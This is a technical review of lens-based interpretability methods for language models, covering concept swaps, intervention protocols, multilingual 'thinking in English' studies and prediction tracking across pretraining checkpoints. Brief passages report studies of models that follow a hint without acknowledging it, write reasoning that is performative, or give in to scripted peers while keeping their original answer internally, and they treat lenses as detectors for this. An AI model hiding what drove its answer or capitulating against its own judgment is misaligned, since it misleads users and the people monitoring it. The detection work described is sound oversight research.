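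They repeated the experiment on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The new answer ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit lens and tuned lens vectors worked substantially less often.

The swap might instead insert the answer directly, if the spider vector contains a bit of "8" and the ant vector a bit of "6". As a control, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and varied the layers at which they made each swap. If the concept vectors worked by carrying the answers, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect about 17% earlier at the median, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

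The control gives less clear results on an open-weight model. Nanda reports that on some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer was about as effective as swapping the intermediate concept. For those prompts, "France" and "Paris" may share a general French direction, and both swaps may work by changing it.

Gurnee and colleagues also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging the hidden states over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways and subtracting the average over all concepts. They split each vector into a part made of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens vectors at their original strength. So the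 lens identifies a small part of the representation that has much of the effect on these answers. Not everything the model does depends on that part. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the same way, the model named the wrong language if asked but kept writing fluent Spanish.

### Where the readings fail

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Either the early layers contain little that the model could put into words, or they contain it in a form that an average over so many later layers can't recover. For evidence that didn't depend on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the depth, it switched abruptly from one country to the other. The lens becomes readable at about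 the same depth, so the boundary probably reflects a real change in the model, though the lens could still understate what the earlier layers contain.

The lens is also limited to concepts that have their own token. It shows "photosynthesis" as "phot" at best, and a reader has to guess the rest. The researchers tried to get around this with a "template lens", which averages the hidden states just before a given word in many passages. It then subtracts the average for other words and corrects for how the entries vary together. This lens recovered longer words about as well as short ones. However, it sometimes showed answers too early, as the tuned lens does, probably because it too is fitted to what precedes an output rather than what causes it.

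A model's vocabulary can also help the lens show an idea. Qwen's vocabulary includes several Chinese phrases as single tokens, including one for "what does it mean". Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found such tokens in readings of ambiguous text, including at line breaks in poetry before the word "poem" appeared. Subtracting the tokens' vectors made the model worse at working out the context. The researchers call the finding preliminary because the subtraction might have disrupted the model more generally. A model without those tokens could represent the same idea, but the lens would have no single token to show for it.

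The first-order average can also miss a neuron's effect. Suppose a neuron activates only when its input exceeds 5, and the input is 3 on most of the text used to fit the lens. A small change to the input then has no effect, so the Jacobian leaves the neuron out. On another prompt, the same concept could be strong enough to raise the input to 6, and the lens would miss the neuron's contribution. Small changes in the fitting procedure matter less. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat both other lenses, and that neither restricting the text nor excluding certain positions gave a meaningful improvement. They drew their default prompts from a pretraining-like mixture, so these findings are weak evidence about a lens fitted on, for example, only source code.

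### Replication and use on open models

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia fitted a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B on only 25 prompts of 128 tokens, skipping the first four positions because the hidden states there were unusually large. They report replicating the main findings. They also fitted a lens for a much larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, using four prompts and about an hour on eight H200 processors. That lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they checked it less carefully. Neuronpedia's interactive website, *Jacobian Lens*, now offers ready-made lenses for open models, each fitted separately.

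*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on the model where the plain logit lens first became known. A failure on a small model from 2019 doesn't contradict the results of Gurnee and colleagues, who studied large production models and say they don't know how their findings change with size. But it makes it risky to assume that the lens will work on the small models researchers often use to study training.

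Nanda expects false positives and recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A commenter on the review tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using the lens to detect when the model had followed a hint without saying so. The detector scored 0.746 on new examples, against 0.690 for a method that used only the words in the transcript. This lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. A lens used as a detector needs a text-only comparison like this, because part of what it detects may already be visible in the transcript.

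### Neurons that keep their meaning across layers

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also uses the Jacobian lens to interpret the fixed output vectors of individual MLP neurons. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention John. The neuron's output is the same name in both cases, though judged by its inputs it seems to mix unrelated topics.

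Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and conclude that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis. If the model instead encoded "John" differently at each layer, a vector that means "John" at layer 28 should mean something else when added at layer 15.

This is compatible with the drift that Belrose and colleagues measured in Pythia 12B, because their covariance matrices describe the whole hidden state, and the entries with the most variance dominate those matrices. Suppose a hidden state has four uncorrelated entries. The first two encode cat and dog, with a variance of 1 each at every layer, and the other two hold information about grammar. At layer 10 the third entry has a variance of 10 and the fourth has none, and at layer 30 these two variances are swapped. The cosine similarity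 of the two covariance matrices is then 2/102, or about 0.02, even though cat and dog have exactly the same directions at both layers.

Real models may have the same imbalance. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues could attribute at most 10% of the variance in hidden states to a small set of active lens vectors. The other 90% or more can change a lot from layer to layer while the directions for words stay the same. Tuned-lens translators could fail at distant layers for the same reason, because they use the whole hidden state, not only the part that encodes words.

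The neuron result is also compatible with some drift in the word directions themselves. Gurnee and colleagues compared each token's Jacobian-lens vector with its logit-lens vector. The average cosine similarity was near zero in the first third of the network and rose to about 0.7 by around 58% of the depth. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is small for vectors with thousands of entries, because random ones are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. A neuron's vector can therefore turn noticeably relative to the direction for "John" and still be closer to it than to any other word's direction. This no longer holds when the similarity is near zero, so a fixed basis seems least likely in the early layers.

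Shone and Dunlap's result doesn't cover information that single tokens can't name, such as the grammar entries in the example. For the information it does cover, some evidence suggests the readings are useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their Jacobian-lens readings and used these neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

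## Testing whether the model uses what the lens shows

Suppose a lens shows "Texas" while a model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". We might conclude that the hidden state contains something the lens decodes as "Texas", that this hidden state affects the answer, or that the model uses Texas as the state whose capital it must name. Each claim is stronger than the last and needs its own experiment.

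| Claim | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| A lens can decode "Texas" from the hidden state | Compare its rank with the ranks of other states, over many prompts | "Texas" ranks well above states unrelated to the question |
| The hidden state affects the output | Replace all of it with the one from a prompt about Oakland | The answer changes |
| The model uses the content as the token suggests | Change only the "Texas" part to "California" | The answer becomes "Sacramento" |

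In the last experiment, "Sacramento" should appear only if the later layers look up the capital of whichever state the vector encodes, whereas almost any large disturbance can make "Austin" less likely.

Readings alone can be misleading. The later layers may not use a token that is readable in a vector, and they may depend on information that doesn't correspond to any high-ranking token.

### Editing along the direction the lens reads

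Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found both errors in Gemma-3-4B-it, a model with 34 layers. Their tool shows the usual grid of layers and token positions, and lets the user edit a hidden state and rerun the layers above it. To swap one word for another, it computes

new h = h − (h · old) old + s · |h · old| new.

Here "old" and "new" are the two words' lens directions, scaled to length 1, and s is the strength of the edit. If the hidden state has a component of 2 along "Texas" and s is 4, the edit removes that component and adds 4 × 2 = 8 units along "California". The Jacobian lens gives better directions for this edit than the logit lens, as in the spider-to-ant swaps by Gurnee and colleagues.

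At the token "Dallas", the Jacobian lens ranked the correct US state among its top five words from layer 7 (the median over 25 questions about US cities), while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. Swapping the US state for another at layer 21 produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, about as often as replacing the whole hidden state, and random edits never did. From layer 25, even replacing the whole hidden state at "Dallas" had no effect, because the necessary information had already been copied to the last token. The logit lens therefore shows the US state in only about three of the layers where the answer depends on it.

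"Texas" is also readable at the last token, from about layer 23, but swapping it there gave the new capital in at most 8% of pairs. In the Dallas example, the model answered "California" instead. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the state is readable at this position but unused, although the edit did affect the output by making the model say the state's name rather than look up its capital. Each edit also changed only one layer. Before layer 25, attention could copy "Texas" from the earlier position again and undo the edit, so swapping the state at both positions and at several layers would be a stronger test.

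The opposite error, missing a word that the hidden state contains, appeared when the model had to give antonyms or translate English words into French. Replacing the word's hidden state with one from another prompt changed the answer to match in 80% of antonym cases and 88% of translation cases, so the later layers used something in that vector. Yet swaps along either lens's directions worked at most 7% of the time. At layer 4, the Jacobian lens ranked the word only about 200th at the word's own position. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse, as one would expect from a lens that averages over contexts.

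The tool also shows why making a model say a word is weak evidence that it was using that word. When Zahedi and colleagues pushed the last token's hidden state along the unembedding vector of an unrelated answer, such as "Tokyo" in a question about France, the model gave that answer in at least 90% of cases from layers 6–8 onwards. This happens because the added vector passes along the residual stream almost unchanged and the output layer reads it directly.

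### Causal basis extraction

Editing tests one word at a time. To test more generally whether the tuned lens relies on the same parts of a hidden state as the model does, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction.

1. Choose a direction v and erase it from the hidden states by mean ablation, which sets each state's component along v to its average over a dataset.
2. Measure the influence of v on the lens, which is the average KL divergence between the lens's readings before and after the erasure.
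3. Search for the direction with the greatest influence. Then search for the next one among directions at right angles to those already found, and repeat.
4. Erase each direction from the model's own hidden states at that layer, at every token position, run the remaining layers, and measure the KL divergence in the final output.
5. Compare each direction's influence on the lens with its influence on the model.

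In the toy model, let v be (0, 1), the direction for dog, and suppose the second entry averages 0.5 over the dataset. Erasing v turns the hidden state (1, 2) into (1, 0.5), and the lens's top token changes from dog to cat. The lens therefore depends on this direction, and the fourth step is to test whether the model does too.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two sets of influences had a rank correlation of 0.89. If a translator had learned to use something the model ignores, we would see directions with a strong influence on the lens and a weak one on the model, but there were none. The search covers only directions that matter to the lens, so it cannot rule out that the model also depends on directions the lens barely uses, and the model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens. Layer 18 is also fairly late in a 24-layer network, so much of what moves the lens there passes straight to the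 output.

KL divergence measures how large a change is, but not which tokens become more likely. Erasing a direction might make "dog" more likely in the reading and less likely in the output, yet its influence on both would still be large. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran a second test on Pythia 160M. At each layer, they replaced a hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from a randomly chosen input, one token position at a time. They then compared the changes in the reading and the model's output, using a cosine similarity between the changes in log probability, weighted so that rare tokens count little. If the edit raises the odds of "dog" over "cat" in both, that counts towards agreement even if the odds rise more in one than the other.

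The changes were more alike in later layers, as they must be when fewer layers remain. They were also somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, although each lens was tested on the directions that most affected its own output.

This is good evidence that the tuned lens tracks the model's eventual prediction, but the test doesn't suit intermediate steps. When a swap turns "Texas" into "California", the reading moves towards "California" while the output moves towards "Sacramento". These changes would look poorly aligned even though the model used the state as the token suggests.

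### When two methods agree

Another common check is to read the same vector with a second method, such as Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into another prompt. That prompt might contain a few examples of a word followed by itself, such as "cat → cat", and then a placeholder. The vector replaces the hidden state at the placeholder, and the model's continuation is the reading.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares Patchscopes with the logit lens on 8,864 steps of written reasoning from three models and seven benchmarks. Both methods were used to test whether the hidden state at the end of a step already gave the correct answer. At mid-depth, they agreed on about three quarters of the steps, and only Patchscopes found the answer on the rest. At the final layer, they agreed on 74.7%, and only the lens found the answer on 1.5%. The paper concludes that the lens is conservative,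 and that its scores for how closely the written answer matches the internal one in timing are lower bounds.

The one-sided disagreement suggests that the lens misses a lot. At the final layer, the lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction, so a miss there is hardly a decoding failure. A model that has just finished a reasoning step will usually start another sentence, so the answer can be present without being the next word.

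But Patchscopes may also report results that the original run had not yet computed at that point, because it runs the hidden state through further layers. For example, it could decode a vector containing 7 and 5 as "12". Disagreement would also be one-sided if Patchscopes reported the correct answer on nearly every step. Testing it on plausible wrong answers would show how often it reports the correct one.

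Even perfect agreement would support only the first of the three claims. Both methods read the same vector, so both can find information that the rest of the model ignores. For example, at the last token, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens both displayed "Texas" before they displayed the capital, but swapping "Texas" almost never produced the new capital.

The same paper also describes an intervention that subtracts α times the hidden state's component along the answer token's unembedding vector, then lets the model generate a new response. Setting α = 1 removes the component, while α = 10 leaves it nine times its original size and pointing the other way. The paper reports results for whichever α among 1, 3, 5 and 10 changed the answer's probability most. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where 11 of 20 answers on a planning benchmark changed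 from right to wrong or the reverse. On a set of hard science questions, at most 10% changed in any model.

These results show that the direction affects the output, but a strong push against the answer's unembedding vector would make the model less likely to produce that word even if it had not computed the answer early. Some responses broke down into repeated fragments of the answer. A fairer test would remove the component exactly once and compare the effect with that of an equally large random edit.

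### Comparing a reading with a control

The first claim also needs care, because a token can rank high for reasons unrelated to the prompt's content. For example, country names may rise whenever a question asks about a country. *Silent Dissent* controls for this by subtracting the reading for a comparable entity.

The study asks models questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Spain, the "bridge" between question and answer, is never mentioned. Scripted peers then insist on a wrong answer, and the researchers look for the original bridge in models that gave in. At each layer in a chosen range, they record whether the bridge ranks among the top 100 tokens. They do the same for a control bridge of the same kind from an unrelated question. The score is

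share of layers with the bridge in the top 100 − share of layers with the control in the top 100.

If Spain is in the top 100 at six of eight layers and the control country is at one, the score is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. The researchers chose the layers using one set of questions and fixed them before testing on questions with different bridges, so they couldn't pick layers that happened to favour their hypothesis.

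| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The scores depend on the cutoff. With the top 10 instead of the top 100, the Jacobian lens scored 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and zero in the other models. The researchers had planned to use 10 but switched to 100 after a cutoff of 10 selected no layers on the development questions.

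To test whether the bridge still mattered, they added its lens direction to the hidden states of models that had given in. At the best strength, the original answer's first token ranked first in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for a control bridge. In Gemma, adding the bridge had no more effect than adding the control, although the bridge was about as readable as in the larger Qwen model. Adding the answer's own direction worked in every model, so the injection method did not cause the failure in Gemma. Gemma may still use the bridge in a way this edit doesn't affect.

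A low score is equally hard to interpret. When a coordinator told the models what to answer, the score for their original bridge fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to almost zero in the others. A model that only has to repeat an answer it was given may never work out the bridge, so a low score doesn't mean the model has abandoned its earlier view.

### Do multilingual models pass through English?

The claim that multilingual models "think in English" rests largely on lens readings. It could mean that middle layers produce English words and later layers translate them, or only that the middle layers' hidden states resemble English words more than words in other languages.

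Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. In one task, the model translated words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. They chose Chinese words that, like their English equivalents, are single tokens. Under the logit lens, neither the English nor the Chinese word was visible in the first half of the layers. Then the probability of the English word ("flower") rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. They avoided the tuned lens because its training would teach it to turn an English-like state into the Chinese output, hiding the effect they were looking for.

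One objection is that the output vocabulary favours English, because many words in other languages have no token of their own. Of the words Wendler and colleagues used, only 13% of the Russian, 43% of the German and 55% of the French were single tokens. When the model only had to repeat a word, English rose first for these languages, but the single-token Chinese words rose alongside English. Tokenization therefore seems to exaggerate the English phase, but it can't explain the whole phase, since English also came first for single-token Chinese words when the model had to translate them or fill in a blank.

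The directions of the unembedding vectors could also favour English, in a subtler way. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state encodes the concept of a flower and the second encodes the language (negative for English, positive for Chinese). Let the unembedding vectors be (1, −1) for "flower" and (0.6, 1) for the Chinese word. A middle-layer state of (3, 0) contains no information about language, yet "flower" scores 3 and the Chinese word 1.8. If later layers add (0, 2), the scores become 1 and 3.8. The lens's top word would change from English to Chinese, although the model never represented an English word.

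Wendler and colleagues favour the explanation that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages. They also found that hidden states in those layers lie mostly outside the directions the output vocabulary uses, so the lens shows only a small part of them.

The size of the effect depends on the model. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English phase in Qwen1.5, whose training was less centred on English. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar had four models write whole sentences and counted how often a word's English equivalent appeared in the readings. For Mandarin, where spelling can't coincide with English, the share ranged from 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual model, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B. English equivalents appeared most often for nouns and verbs. Counting how often equivalents in another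 language, such as German, appear would show how much of this is specific to English.

If the language shown by the lens mattered to the computation, we might expect disturbing it to reduce accuracy. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) added long passages in various languages to cloze questions and measured how much the language shown by the lens shifted between layers. On questions about geography and culture, the correlation between these shifts and accuracy ranged from −0.97 to 0.98 depending on the model and languages. Each correlation used only five data points, so the study is weak evidence on whether the displayed language matters.

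Interventions are more informative. Schut and colleagues added topic vectors to the hidden states while models wrote in languages other than English. Vectors computed from English sentences generally introduced the topic more successfully than vectors from sentences in the output language. The researchers take this as evidence that models select content words in an English-centred space. But these models handle English best, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all the languages share.

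Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to separate concept from language. In Llama 2 7B, they took the last token's hidden state from a prompt translating "book" from German to Italian and inserted it into a prompt translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. When they patched before layer 12, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Between layers 12 and 16 it answered "lemon" in Italian, and after that "book" in Italian. The last token's hidden state therefore contained the output language before it contained the concept.

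They also replaced the hidden states of the word being translated with an average over prompts in several languages, and the translations improved. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a confused mixture. The result supports a shared concept, though that concept could still lie closer to English than to other languages.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested whether the English signal in middle layers carries any particular content. They selected sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last prompt token's hidden state from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they copied the hidden state from a different sentence. The table shows results for Gemma-3-4B where the good run translated into English. The numbers are gains in similarity to the correct English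 translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Layer | Same sentence | Different sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 17 | 36.1 | 31.8 |

At layer 16, the patch switched the output to English equally well whichever sentence it came from. Matching content mattered only from layer 17 on. If the vector at layer 16 had already held the English words of the translation, a vector from another sentence should have put the wrong words in the output. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same two stages in the same order at different depths, although the stages overlapped slightly in Llama.

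All of these good runs came from prompts that asked for English, so the patch shows when that request becomes transferable. It doesn't quite show that the first stage is a default to English, as Qian and Scherrer describe it. Other target languages took effect later, mostly around layers 22 to 24, and much less reliably, which does suggest that English has a special status.

That late onset seems to conflict with the Italian result, where the language switched from layer 12. The tasks may explain the difference. Dumas and colleagues scored only the next token. Qian and Scherrer let the model write a whole sentence, and each new token could still attend to the original prompt and its examples in the old language. Whether the concept or the language comes first may also depend on the task, since a parallel study that Dumas and colleagues cite found that the concept came first in factual recall.

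The evidence supports an English-leaning representation in models trained mostly on English, but not a stage in which they write the answer in English and then translate it. An ambiguous English word such as "bank", which translates into French as "banque" (for money) or "rive" (of a river), could provide a sharper test. If the middle layers contain only the English word, swapping the hidden states of the two meanings in those layers should not change the French translation.

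### A short protocol

1. **Baseline tokens.** Choose comparison tokens of the same kind as the target, such as other states for "Texas", and report the target's reading minus theirs. Check that all of them have single tokens, and include a prompt where the answer is known so that a null result means something.
2. **A second lens.** Repeat the reading with a method that fails differently. The Jacobian lens is a good companion to the logit lens for intermediate steps. If the two disagree, the finding may depend on the instrument.
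3. **Held-out prompts.** Choose the layers, cutoff and edit strength on one set of prompts, then fix them and report results on another set that shares no answers with the first.
4. **An intervention.** Replace the whole hidden state first, to see whether anything in it matters at that layer and position. Then change only the decoded content, predict the new answer in advance, and compare the result with a random edit of the same size. If an ablation does nothing, self-repair may be hiding the effect. In a study of training, repeat the intervention at each checkpoint, because a component's causal effect can reverse while its reading looks much the same.

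## Tracking residual-stream predictions across pretraining

To follow a prediction through pretraining, a researcher runs the same prompts on every checkpoint, applies the logit lens after each layer, and records a logit difference or a rank. The tokens scored also stay the same, usually a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The result is a grid of training steps against layers. For Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers and 154 checkpoints, the last token position of a single prompt fills 3,696 cells.

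If the researcher keeps only prompts that the finished model answers correctly, every curve ends high, and part of the rise comes from the selection. It also helps to decide beforehand what counts as learned, because models lose abilities as well as gain them. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a multilingual model and tested it on 7,200 word translations at every checkpoint. The model got 57.8% right at some point in training but only 32.1% at the end. Counting a word as learned from its first correct translation would therefore include many that the model got wrong by the end.

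The researcher also has to choose an unembedding matrix, since every checkpoint has its own.

### How finely Pythia can date a change

Pythia is the standard material for this work, but the gaps between its 154 checkpoints are uneven.

| Part of training | Gap between checkpoints | Tokens in each gap |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 512 | 1 step, doubling to 256 | 2 million to 0.5 billion |
| Steps 512 to 1,000 | 488 steps | 1 billion |
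| Steps 1,000 to 143,000 | 1,000 steps | 2.1 billion |

A gap of 1,000 steps hardly matters late in training, but a lot changes between steps 512 and 2,000, and the only checkpoint between them is at step 1,000. If a curve is low at step 512 and high at step 1,000, the change may have taken ten steps or all 488. If two abilities appear between those two checkpoints, the checkpoints don't show which came first.

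He, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit with Pythia-6.9B in *Learning to Read Out*. At step 512, a classifier could tell from the final hidden state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choices between "is" and "are" were at chance. By step 1,000, the model's choices had improved. The hidden state therefore contained the information before the model's choices reflected it, but the delay could have been anything from a few steps to several hundred.

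A finer schedule usually requires a new training run. Körner and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints, one for every 185 million tokens. Pythia's later checkpoints are about eleven times as far apart, though it has eight in the first 185 million tokens. Other public models can lack the earliest checkpoints. OLMo-2-7B's begin at step 150, so nobody can compare them with the untrained model.

### Splitting a change in a logit

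Training adjusts the unembedding matrix along with everything else, so a token's score can rise for more than one reason. Let h be the normalised hidden state at one checkpoint and w the token's unembedding vector. By the next checkpoint they have become h + Δh and w + Δw. Multiplying out gives the change in the logit:

(h + Δh) · (w + Δw) − h · w = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

The first term is the effect of the new hidden state under the old matrix, and the second is the effect of the new matrix on the old hidden state. The last term is nonzero only when both have changed.

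Suppose h goes from (1, 2) to (2, 3), and w from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The logit rises from 1 to 5. Since Δh is (1, 1) and Δw is (0, 1), the change in the hidden state accounts for 1 of the 4 points, the change in the matrix for 2, and the interaction between the two changes for 1. We can get the same three numbers by reading each hidden state through each matrix and comparing the logits.

| | Old vector (1, 0) | New vector (1, 1) |
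|---|---|---|
| Old hidden state (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| New hidden state (2, 3) | 2 | 5 |

An ordinary plot across checkpoints shows only the 1 and the 5. The hidden state alone explains a quarter of that rise, but a reader of the plot would probably credit all of it to something the model had learned to compute. The other two cells come from reading one checkpoint's hidden state through another checkpoint's matrix, which He and colleagues call a readout swap.

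The equation also works for a logit difference, with w as the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. This version is safer because anything that training adds equally to every token's vector cancels.

Changes to the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix can cancel each other out. If training doubles the normalisation's learned multiplier for the second entry and halves every token's unembedding weight for that entry, all logits stay the same. In the toy example, a normalised state of (1, 2) becomes (1, 4) and a token vector of (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.5), so the logit is 3 both times. The equation gives terms of 2, −1 and −1, which add up to zero, but each looks like a real change on its own.

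This can happen in practice. In small models that He and colleagues trained with different learning rates for the unembedding matrix, the runs with larger unembedding vectors ended up with smaller normalisation multipliers. So although the split is arithmetically exact, the share of a change attributed to the hidden state depends partly on how the checkpoint divides its scale between the vectors and the multipliers.

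### When the hidden state is ahead of the output

*Learning to Read Out* (He et al., October 2026) is the most direct study of this problem. He et al. used 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models (160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and 32 from OLMo-2-7B. Each prompt had one right and one wrong answer, both single tokens, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They scored the final hidden state with the checkpoint's own unembedding matrix and with those of other checkpoints. They also trained linear classifiers to predict the label, such as singular or plural, directly from the hidden state.

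The opening example is the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" in Pythia-1B at step 1,000. That checkpoint's own unembedding matrix gives "is" a higher score than "are", but the matrix from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, gives "are" the higher score. Someone who looked only at the checkpoint's output would conclude that the model did not yet represent which noun the verb agrees with.

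Over all 320 prompts of this type, the final matrix raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. When the researchers rotated the final matrix to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. If training had only rotated the residual stream, the rotated matrix would have been identical to the step-1,000 matrix and scored 80%. The two matrices must therefore differ by more than a rotation, and the gain depends on the final matrix's original coordinates. However, the rotation is a best fit over about 50,000 tokens, so it may have misplaced the one direction that separates "are" from "is".

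At step 512 the gap between the classifier and the output is much larger. "Best other matrix" in the table is the best matrix from any other checkpoint before the last, chosen on half the prompts and tested on the other half.

| Task and model | Classifier, step 512 | Own matrix, step 512 | Best other matrix, step 512 | Own matrix, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" or "are", Pythia-6.9B | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
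| "is" or "are", Pythia-1B | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| Other verb pairs, Pythia-6.9B | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| "himself" or "herself", Pythia-6.9B | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% |

On the pronoun task, by contrast, the classifier's score had barely changed from its 60% on the untrained model, so the information and the output improved together.

The starting score matters because a classifier can succeed on a model that has learned nothing. Classifiers trained to compare two numbers already scored 86% to 89% at step 0, probably because they could learn a value for each number from its token. On the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, the classifiers were almost perfect, but the model itself chose the right number only 45% to 63% of the time, depending on the wording. The classifier may have done the comparison itself, so this gap doesn't show that the model represents which number is larger but fails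 to output it.

For agreement, the classifiers started close to chance, so the early gap is real. But slow training of the unembedding matrix can't fully explain it. Even the matrix from step 1,000, which is among those in the fourth column, scores no better than chance on the hidden states from step 512, so replacing the matrix alone wouldn't have produced the improvement by step 1,000. The hidden states must have changed too, most likely by moving the information about number into a direction that the matrix uses.

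The evidence for a lagging matrix is clearer in ordinary next-word prediction. He et al. read early Pythia-1B hidden states through matrices from later checkpoints, using 173,229 predictions on Wikipedia text in nine languages. The step-1,000 matrix lowered the average loss by 1.50 nats for states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for states from step 512. But only 2.3% of this text was English, compared with about 97% of Pythia's training data. On the English text, the step-1,000 matrix raised the loss for step-256 states by 0.73 nats, and the best alternative, from step 512, lowered it by only 0.05. For English prompts, which most lens studies use, the lag is therefore much smaller than the 1.50-nat average suggests.

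To test whether the unembedding matrix's learning speed affects these dates, the researchers trained small 31-million-parameter models on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three of the runs differed only in the matrix's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the normal rate. In the slow run, the matrix from step 512 decoded the hidden states from step 256 best, with a gain of 0.91 nats. In the fast run, every checkpoint's own matrix was best. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fast run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's, but by the end all runs were within 0.06 nats of each other.

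I would put more weight on this experiment than on the swaps if the models were larger.

The unembedding matrix holds about 42% of the parameters at this size, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. There was only one run per setting, and changing the learning rate also changes the hidden states, since they train together with the matrix. Still, the experiment shows that an early checkpoint can look much less capable than another purely because its unembedding matrix learns more slowly.

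He and colleagues also looked for the period when the matrix changes most. They described each token's vector at every checkpoint as a sum of several hundred directions from a shared dictionary of tens of thousands, and tracked how those directions grew, faded and turned. In all three Pythia models, several kinds of change coincided between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The vectors began to reflect word meaning around the same time. In Pythia-160M, classifiers could recognise all 35 tested word categories, such as animals, by step 1,000. In OLMo-2-7B, the changes coincided most strongly between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but randomly shifted data matched this result 12% of the time.

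Some of these results depend on which checkpoints the dictionary is fitted to. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the directions were strong early and then faded. When the researchers fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share was 0.02%.

### What carries over to the middle layers

These measurements all use the last layer, but the equation for the change in a logit holds at any layer, with h as the normalised hidden state there and the same Δw throughout. If training turns the vector for "are" towards a direction already present in the hidden states at many layers, "are" will rise at all of those layers between the same two checkpoints. A rise at many layers is a reason to suspect that the unembedding matrix caused it, but an early layer that starts adding more to the residual stream also raises the readings of the layers after it. Reading the earlier checkpoint's hidden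 states through the later matrix would help to separate the two causes.

The size of the effect may well differ by layer. Training fits the last hidden state and the matrix directly to each other, but between layer 10 and the output are other layers that are also changing. "Are" could become readable at layer 10 because that layer has started to compute something new, or because it now encodes old information in a form closer to the output's. Such re-encoding can also happen at the last layer, as it probably did for the subject's number between steps 512 and 1,000. But layer 10 can keep the information in a different form even at the end of training, because later layers can convert it. Linear classifiers work at any depth, so someone could repeat the comparison at each layer.

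### Choosing a matrix

| Option | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each checkpoint's own matrix | What would this checkpoint predict if it stopped at this layer? | Mixes changes in the hidden state with changes in the matrix |
| The final matrix | How well does this hidden state fit the finished model's output directions? | A low score may only mean that the coordinates have changed |
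| A lens refitted at each checkpoint | How much of this checkpoint's own prediction can a learned map extract? | The map changes too, and it copies the checkpoint's output |

A checkpoint's own matrix is the natural choice for questions about behaviour because it gives the model's real output at the last layer. With this matrix, the reading in the toy example rises from 1 to 5.

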